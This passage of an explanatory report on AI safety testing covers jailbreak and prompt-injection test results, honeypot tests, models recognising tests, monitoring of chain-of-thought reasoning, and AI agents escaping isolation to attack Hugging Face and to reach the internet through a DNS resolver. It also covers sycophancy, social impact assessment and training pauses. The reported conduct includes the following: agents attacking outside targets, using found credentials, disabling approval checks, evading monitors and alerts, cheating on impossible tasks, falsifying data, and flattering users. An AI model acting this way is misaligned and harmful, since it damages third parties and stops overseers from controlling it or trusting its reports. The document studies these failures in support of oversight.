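In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the safeguards fail. Many look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks. Sol refused 10.3% and 59.0%, but the comparison favors Astra because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had kept out of training.

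OpenAI then attacked the model and its other safeguards together. One part of this testing used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the time used to run the attacking programs. The attackers could see Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks. They received feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

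SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote its own set of requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The company's own figure was 98.2%, and it would have been too confident if it had relied on that alone. Astra also answered fewer harmless requests than Sol, 95.3% compared with 99%.

A model that resists nearly every attack can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document that an agent reads. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in such attacks, used a harder set and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts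 per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol.

### Testing how it behaves as an agent

An agent can do damage without a malicious user, so testers also look at how it behaves when its task gets difficult. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and set up a honeypot, an off-limits target that would have let them cheat. The model Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

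Other tests gave worse results. When a warning such as an access-denied message blocked them, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work, Sol caused an outcome that the user hadn't authorised in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The default instructions to ask for confirmation reduced these rates to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

For its most realistic test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. In one Astra case, the user had asked why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a credential inside a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking anyone.

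### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate. Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks produced no flags at the highest severity, meaning misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan, so the true rate could still be as high as about 55 per million. To get the bound below one in a million, OpenAI would need about 3 million clean trials, and another 3 million if it then changed the model enough that the earlier results no longer applied.

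That is optimistic, since it assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand variations on one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. OpenAI makes a similar point about its honeypot, which tested only two planted targets in one unusual kind of task.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a different version of the same test. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, though everything Astra could reach was simulated. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It sometimes invented identities to trick the maintainers of other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still went after outside targets in 2 of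 500 runs.

OpenAI's honeypot had produced no attacks. Both results can be accurate, but someone who saw only OpenAI's would have far too favorable a view of how Astra behaves when it is stuck. This is the best argument for outside testing in the card. Outsiders have less reason to want a good result, and they think of different tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often recognised that it was in a test. AISI also had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of how easily Astra could escape monitoring while working as an agent.

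### The report to those who decide

OpenAI staff put the evidence on safeguards into an internal report. The company's Safety Advisory Group based a recommendation on it, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were good enough for release. The public card leaves out details that might help attackers.

Astra behaved better than Sol in most tests, but it was harder to monitor, partly because it wrote shorter and less revealing chains of thought. The decision-makers had to weigh these findings against each other. OpenAI held that good behaviour matters most and that monitoring is a second layer of protection.

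I would be more comfortable with this if the two findings were independent, but they aren't entirely.

The monitor counted serious misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by judging Astra's chain of thought, so some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could come from a less revealing chain of thought. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new evidence of good behaviour, but the card does not give the limit.

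Six days after release, OpenAI also added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

### How long testing takes

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI staff that the company had squeezed the final safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

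OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a more reassuring account of the same model. More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. Both accounts could be true if outsiders tested unfinished versions for months and staff tested the nearly finished model for dangerous abilities in the last week, which would have left little time to act on a bad result.

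In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had previously taken months. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

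The reply has some merit, since Apollo got through tens of thousands of runs in its three days with Astra, which would have been impossible by hand. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. It helps less when a tester notices something odd and needs to work out what it means. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on Astra's simulated attacks when OpenAI published the card.

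OpenAI sometimes takes longer when a result worries it. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while the company strengthened and tested the safeguards. Even when a schedule is extended, outside testers may get only a few days to do their work.

### Models that recognise a test

Astra's chain of thought showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original staff traffic. Apollo's tests were easier to spot, and Astra expressed such suspicions in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

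If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it usually behaves. Suppose it passes all 1,000 trials but recognises half of them as tests. Only the other 500 are good evidence of its usual behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it doesn't mention recognising a test, the testers don't know which trials to discard.

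OpenAI checked for this by leaving out every task in which either model voiced a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but the check covers only suspicions that the models wrote down. Astra can do a lot more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve maths problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

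Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. A model may attack a target because it thinks the target is fake, and in AISI's exercises Astra often considered that its target might be. Such attacks are still a concern because, as AISI points out, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions in earlier incidents.

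### Changes after testing

Testers often work on a version slightly different from the one the public gets. Apollo, for example, tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. Small changes after that are probably harmless, but nobody can be sure without testing again, and a last-minute fix for one problem can cause another.

In safety testing, the safeguards matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and only Fable has the extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test showing that Fable resists jailbreaks would therefore be weak evidence about Mythos. New products raise a similar issue. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model but work in quite different circumstances from a chatbot.

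Results also depend on small details of the test. When OpenAI slightly updated its alignment tests in September, the rate at which Sol tried to get round a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%, even though the model was the same. Comparisons between two models are more reliable when both are tested on exactly the same version of the test.

### Why testing before release is too late

A model can do harm as soon as it has tools and something to use them on, which is usually well before release. The 34 flagged cases show what this might look like inside a company. In one, Astra changed a safeguard that restricted which code could go into live use. In another, it set up an agent to run repeatedly, gave it far more permissions than the job needed and switched off the requirement to approve each action.

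OpenAI now requires a model of this class to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, and then restricts access for an initial period. It also monitors all Astra activity that involves tools, including during training and evaluation, and alerts people who can stop the work.

These measures are sensible, but the monitoring is imperfect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage copies of its internal systems, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would page the security team. In another experiment, just telling Astra about a monitor that read its chain of thought led it to write less, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

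Even testing before internal use may be too late, because models also act during training. The events of July 2026 began with training runs for research models that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to one internal research model, although agents running on Sol also took part.

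The first signs had come in May, when agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system. But the leaders handling the problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so the company restarted its hacking tests, and within days the agents were communicating again.

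In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. Some recognised in their chains of thought that this was outside their task but continued.

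The test had encouraged this by accident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

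Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July but, according to the programmer Simon Willison, did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company connected it to the break-in the next day and went public on 21 July. By then the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The earlier behaviour in training was outside their scope, so the public has to rely on OpenAI to explain how the agents learned to act this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, where two of the three investigators work,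 thinks fully investigating the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months.

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test than they would have been in customers' hands. Testers have a reason to weaken safeguards when measuring ability, since otherwise they mostly measure the safeguards. But this leaves isolation and monitoring as the main protection for everyone else. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

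Testers can instead simulate everything, as AISI did, so that the model has nothing real to attack. However, Astra sometimes detected mistakes in the simulation. More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests but more dangerous when something goes wrong.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened isolation and monitoring. Requiring safeguards while a Critical model is still in development is difficult because a developer normally finds out whether a model is Critical by testing it. The developer therefore needs strong safeguards in place before it knows whether they are necessary.

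## Assessing social impact before release

A developer tests its system for safety by looking for ways it can fail or people can abuse it. A social impact assessment also covers what happens when the system works and people use it as intended.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that writes excellent job applications. It never invents a qualification or leaks a CV, so it passes its safety tests. But if nearly every applicant uses it, employers can't learn much from a cover letter. They may go back to hiring people their staff already know, which hurts applicants without contacts. This is a structural risk, and no test of a single conversation would reveal it, because the harm comes from widespread use.

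*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any period, and focuses on measurable harms.

### The steps of an assessment

There is no official standard for these assessments. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* contains many of the ingredients, though. For the job-application assistant, an assessment might go like this:

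1. **Who is affected?** The list includes applicants who use the assistant, applicants who don't, employers, and the workers who labelled its training data.
2. **Which effects matter?** The assistant might write worse letters for non-native speakers, expose personal details, or change how employers hire.
3. **What evidence would show them?** The developer can compare letters for different groups in its own offices. To learn about hiring, it could offer the assistant in a few towns and compare who gets interviews there and in similar towns.
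4. **What would change the decision?** The developer could commit to holding the assistant back if applicants without contacts get noticeably fewer interviews in the pilot towns.

The last step is the easiest to skip. A developer that hasn't said in advance which results would stop a release can nearly always find a reason to go ahead.

Partnership on AI asks developers to write guidelines on when not to release a model and to adapt their plans to what they find, but it lets them decide the threshold. For specialised models with downloadable weights, it treats consulting affected users as optional, and expects a review team from several disciplines only when a use is sensitive, for example because it could injure someone. The developer therefore judges which uses are sensitive, possibly before speaking to anyone who would disagree.

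### The categories of social impact

Solaiman and colleagues built their list of impacts from workshops with thirty experts, a further session with thirty researchers and a year of literature reviews. They separate what a developer can measure in a system before anyone has chosen a use for it from what appears only once people use it. The first group has seven categories:

| Category | What a developer might measure |
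|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Whether the model associates certain groups with negative words or images |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, threats, and whose values its answers reflect |
| Disparate performance | Whether it works worse for some groups of people |
| Privacy and data protection | Whether it reveals personal information from its training data |
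| Financial costs | The cost of training and running it |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions |
| Data and content moderation labour | The pay and conditions of the people who label data and review content |

The second group has five:

- Trustworthiness and autonomy, including trust in the media and overreliance on AI.
- Inequality, marginalisation and violence.
- Concentration of authority, including surveillance, military use and the spread of one culture's norms.
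- Labour and creativity, including jobs and intellectual property.
- Ecosystem and environment, including wider gaps between those with and without resources.

The first group is easier to measure, but the measurements can still mislead. A stereotype test may flag a true statement, such as "lactose intolerance is common in this population." Testers sometimes evaluate a multilingual model only in English. For the second group, a developer may need to survey people in several countries repeatedly, and the economic effects depend partly on uses nobody has thought of yet.

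Solaiman and colleagues also point out that a good score cannot justify a use that violates people's rights. A face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is fairer than one that doesn't, but a government could use it to track all its critics.

### Who does the assessing

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, checked how often anyone reports on the seven measurable categories. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each on a four-point scale:

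- 0 for no evaluation.
- 1 for a vague mention.
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party papers averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose and scored their sources. They searched for third-party papers by category and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was almost certain to include details about bias. They scored developers on all seven categories whether or not a report covered them. Still, the highest average among the 16 developers they list separately was only 1.30, for Google. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

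Reuel and colleagues give developers' scores by quarter. Averaging these by year, with each model counted equally, shows where reporting has declined:

| Category | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025 to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Disparate performance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
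| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Moderation labour | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reuel and colleagues also found the decline within companies, though new developers entering the sample could account for some of it. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The trend for bias is less clear than the one for environmental impact, since the bias score recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter.

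The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that companies consider bias but that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said companies often evaluate models only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business metrics or regulation requires it. Another said companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad.

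These scores measure disclosure. A company might assess its models carefully and publish nothing, or describe a poor test in great detail. Outsiders can partly make up for missing tests of bias, but they can't work out what a company paid its data labellers or how much electricity it used unless the company tells them.

More recent work suggests that the gaps remain. Reuel and colleagues kept their main findings when they published their study at a conference in 2026. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study for Partnership on AI in which Pratt and Tanjaya used more than 150 documents to examine how 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

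*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that tracks published results for 5,816 models and finds systematic gaps in them. It also warns about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as if it were evidence of a rigorous test.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

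During this stage of training, a model learns to write responses that earn a higher score. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. The company believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

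- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically flag sycophancy.
- A small share of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and they seemed to like it.

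None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

The company then weighed a few testers' unease against good test results and released the update. Although it can't let every vague worry stop a launch, the favourable A/B test result should have carried little weight against this one. The test mainly measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model is likely to do well on that.

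OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had a problem, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

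Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These changes are sensible, but Fortune (2025) reported that experts see sycophancy as an industry-wide problem and think fully fixing it would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

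OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its tests of every future model. It already tested for suicide. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, but they agreed with each other about whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, which is part of what makes such testing difficult.

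By the time it released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was testing these topics with simulated users who keep talking and react to what the model writes. It scored every reply, which makes sense because these problems can build up over a long conversation. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in all six categories of a separate set of tests for users under 18.

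The next month, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both could be right, since a model can be much safer for teenagers than the last one and still not be safe enough.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The main objection to the duty to assess social impact before release is that nobody can foresee a technology's social effects while the technology is still easy to change. The effects become clear only once many people use it, and by then they are hard to reverse and changing the technology is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

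GPT-4o gives some support to both halves. OpenAI missed the update's sycophancy before release, and it admits it can't predict every issue. It reversed the update within days, but only because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers, where nobody could download the weights. Users' attachment can make even a model like this hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying users within days.

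But the dilemma applies more to some impacts than to others. Before release, a developer can measure the electricity it uses for training and find out what its contractors pay data labellers. Environmental costs, the category in which reporting fell furthest, are among the easier impacts to know about in advance. There are three partial remedies for impacts that are hard to foresee.

#### Pilots

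A developer can release a system to a small group and watch what happens. This works best for effects on individual users and works badly for the job-application assistant, because employers won't stop reading cover letters if only 1% of applicants use it. To test for that effect, the developer would have to offer the assistant to almost everyone in some towns, and even then national employers might not change their habits.

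#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers real use, but serious effects can be rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, then out of a million users it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so most alarms would be false. The company could still use the detector to see whether the problem is growing, as long as the false alarm rate stays the same, but some people will already have been harmed by the time it sees an increase.

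#### Randomised studies before launch

A developer can randomly give some people the new model and others the old one. Because the assignment is random, differences between the two groups probably come from the model if the groups are large.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial along these lines in March 2025, the month before the sycophantic update. Almost 1,000 people used chatbots by text or with different voices, and had different kinds of conversation. The trial was large enough to study average loneliness, but at a rate of 0.07%, fewer than one participant would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

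To detect changes in rare effects, a study has to be much larger. If the rate is *p*₁ with the old model and *p*₂ with the new one, each group needs roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To detect a doubling of that rate, a study would need about 16,000 people in each group. To detect a rise of one fifth, it would need about 290,000.

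Most academics couldn't run a study of 290,000 people, but OpenAI could have run one with about 0.06% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, without releasing the new model to the rest. The harder problems are deciding what to measure and waiting long enough, since people may take months to become dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the right basic design but didn't measure the right things.

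### Compulsory assessments

Some governments already require impact assessments, but mostly for particular kinds of harm or particular users. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's regulator said it had not seen such an assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU the following month, after giving users more information and changing their privacy controls.

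Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. Their answers to a questionnaire place the system at one of four impact levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The duty to complete the assessment falls on the department, not on the company that built the system. The EU's AI Act likewise requires public bodies and certain companies that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

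None of these rules clearly requires a developer to find out whether its chatbot flatters people into bad decisions. Georgetown Law (2025) comes closer, proposing regular, formal child safety assessments that companies would have to share with independent auditors and government bodies, including state attorneys general.

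## Pausing and abandoning projects

A bad test result protects people only if the developer is prepared to stop. Askell and colleagues had in mind a drastic step, abandoning a project that fails to meet the safety standard. Most stops reported in the news are milder. In 2026, for example, OpenAI twice halted training of its most advanced models, gave up on one training run and cancelled a release, but it kept trying to build more capable models of the same kind.

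### Four kinds of stopping

News reports often use "pause", "halt" and "cancel" loosely for four different acts.

| Act | What it costs the developer | What the developer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Time, and the use of any hardware that stands idle | The weights so far, the data, the code and the staff |
| Discarding a training run | The computing power already spent on it | The data, the code, the staff and some knowledge of what went wrong |
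| Cancelling a release | Revenue from the model, and perhaps a lead over rivals | A finished model that staff can still use |
| Giving up a line of research | Future products, and often the specialists who wanted to build them | Know-how, published papers and whatever nobody deleted |

Pausing training is technically easy because developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training and can resume from the latest one. The cost depends on whether the hardware sits idle. If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $67 million. The company will probably find other work for most of them, in which case the main drawback is that its next model comes out later.

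Discarding a training run is usually more expensive than pausing it. Suppose a developer discovers 60 days into a run that the model has learned to break rules. Going back to a copy from day 40 would lose 20 days of work, and starting again would lose all 60. But going back only helps if the problem began after day 40, which is hard to know because a model can learn to break rules long before a test reveals it.

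A developer that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally for research or to produce training data for the next model. Cancelling therefore protects the public from misuse but leaves most of the risks of internal deployment.

Of these acts, only giving up a line of research clearly counts as abandoning a project in the 2019 sense. It is also hard to make permanent, because the engineers keep what they learned even if the weights are deleted, and they can start again later or take their knowledge to a competitor.

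### The open letter of 2023

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

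By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, several researchers at DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield, who had helped write the 2019 definition of responsible AI development.

The letter proposed that other AI research continue while laboratories and independent experts spent the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside audits, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is much stricter than the tolerable risk in the 2019 definition, and probably nobody could have met it in six months.

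No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

Altman's complaint was partly fair. A developer can't measure how powerful a model is before training it, so the laboratories would have needed a substitute, such as the amount of computing power. The letter also set a minimum length for the pause without specifying what evidence should end it. But it quoted OpenAI's own suggestion that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and argued that the time had come. When OpenAI paused in 2026, it acted alone, for weeks instead of months, and set its own conditions for resuming.

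### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

| When | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the year | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | After new tests and monitoring, with limited access |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Task by task; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
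| Disclosed on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at that date |
| After 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |

The earliest of these stops was small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work on hard problems for a long time. OpenAI withdrew access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions rather than single steps. This is roughly how a pause should work, because the company learned something specific and used it before continuing.

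#### The July and August stops

The larger stops followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first switched off its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Fairly quickly, it brought back a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights according to a score. During the pause, the company attacked and strengthened its own research environments and extended its monitoring.

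On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also pausing internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. These requirements allowed some training and evaluation of Astra to continue. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which was sensible because the pause would otherwise have delayed the research needed to end it.

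OpenAI held back its largest planned training run before anything had gone wrong in it. The company wanted to train smaller models first, see how they behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some costs continue after a pause ends. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. OpenAI also has a rule for much smaller pauses, under which staff should pause an activity if the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Staff therefore stop when they are unsure, whereas in early July OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests without knowing how much its agents had been communicating.

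#### The September stop

The new security measures failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task was supposed to have no internet access, but it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

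The monitoring worked much better than the isolation. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert within another three. In July, OpenAI's alarm had come three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. So the summer pause had probably helped, even though it had left at least one way out.

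OpenAI announced the second stop on 25 September. It covered training, evaluation and any internal use of the latest models with tools, but ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests it began before the announcement. The stop therefore lasted between six and eleven days.

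OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run. 北京商报 reports that the scoring system in that run already penalised escapes of this kind, and that OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment training. Starting again makes sense if the penalty had failed, because more penalties might have taught the same model either to stop escaping or to escape less visibly. OpenAI kept its data, methods and staff, and the public does not know how much computing power the abandoned run had used.

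### When and why work resumed

Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and to carry out more red-teaming of the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also told the Associated Press it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

Training resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn this until 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI also barred internet access during training of its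 most advanced models.

(A shorter Reuters item, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the escape to 2 September. This conflicts with the 20 September date in OpenAI's technical report and is probably a mistake.)

Finding new flaws shows that the red-teaming was serious, but others may remain. If two teams search independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%, so its 8 flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about 6. The real number is likely to be higher, since a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

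A second team from outside the company would also have less reason to want training to resume. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore seems to have relied mostly on its assessment of its own work when it decided to resume training.

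Reuters' account also leaves unclear what happened to the largest planned run. OpenAI may have resumed ordinary training while still holding that run back.

### What Anthropic paused

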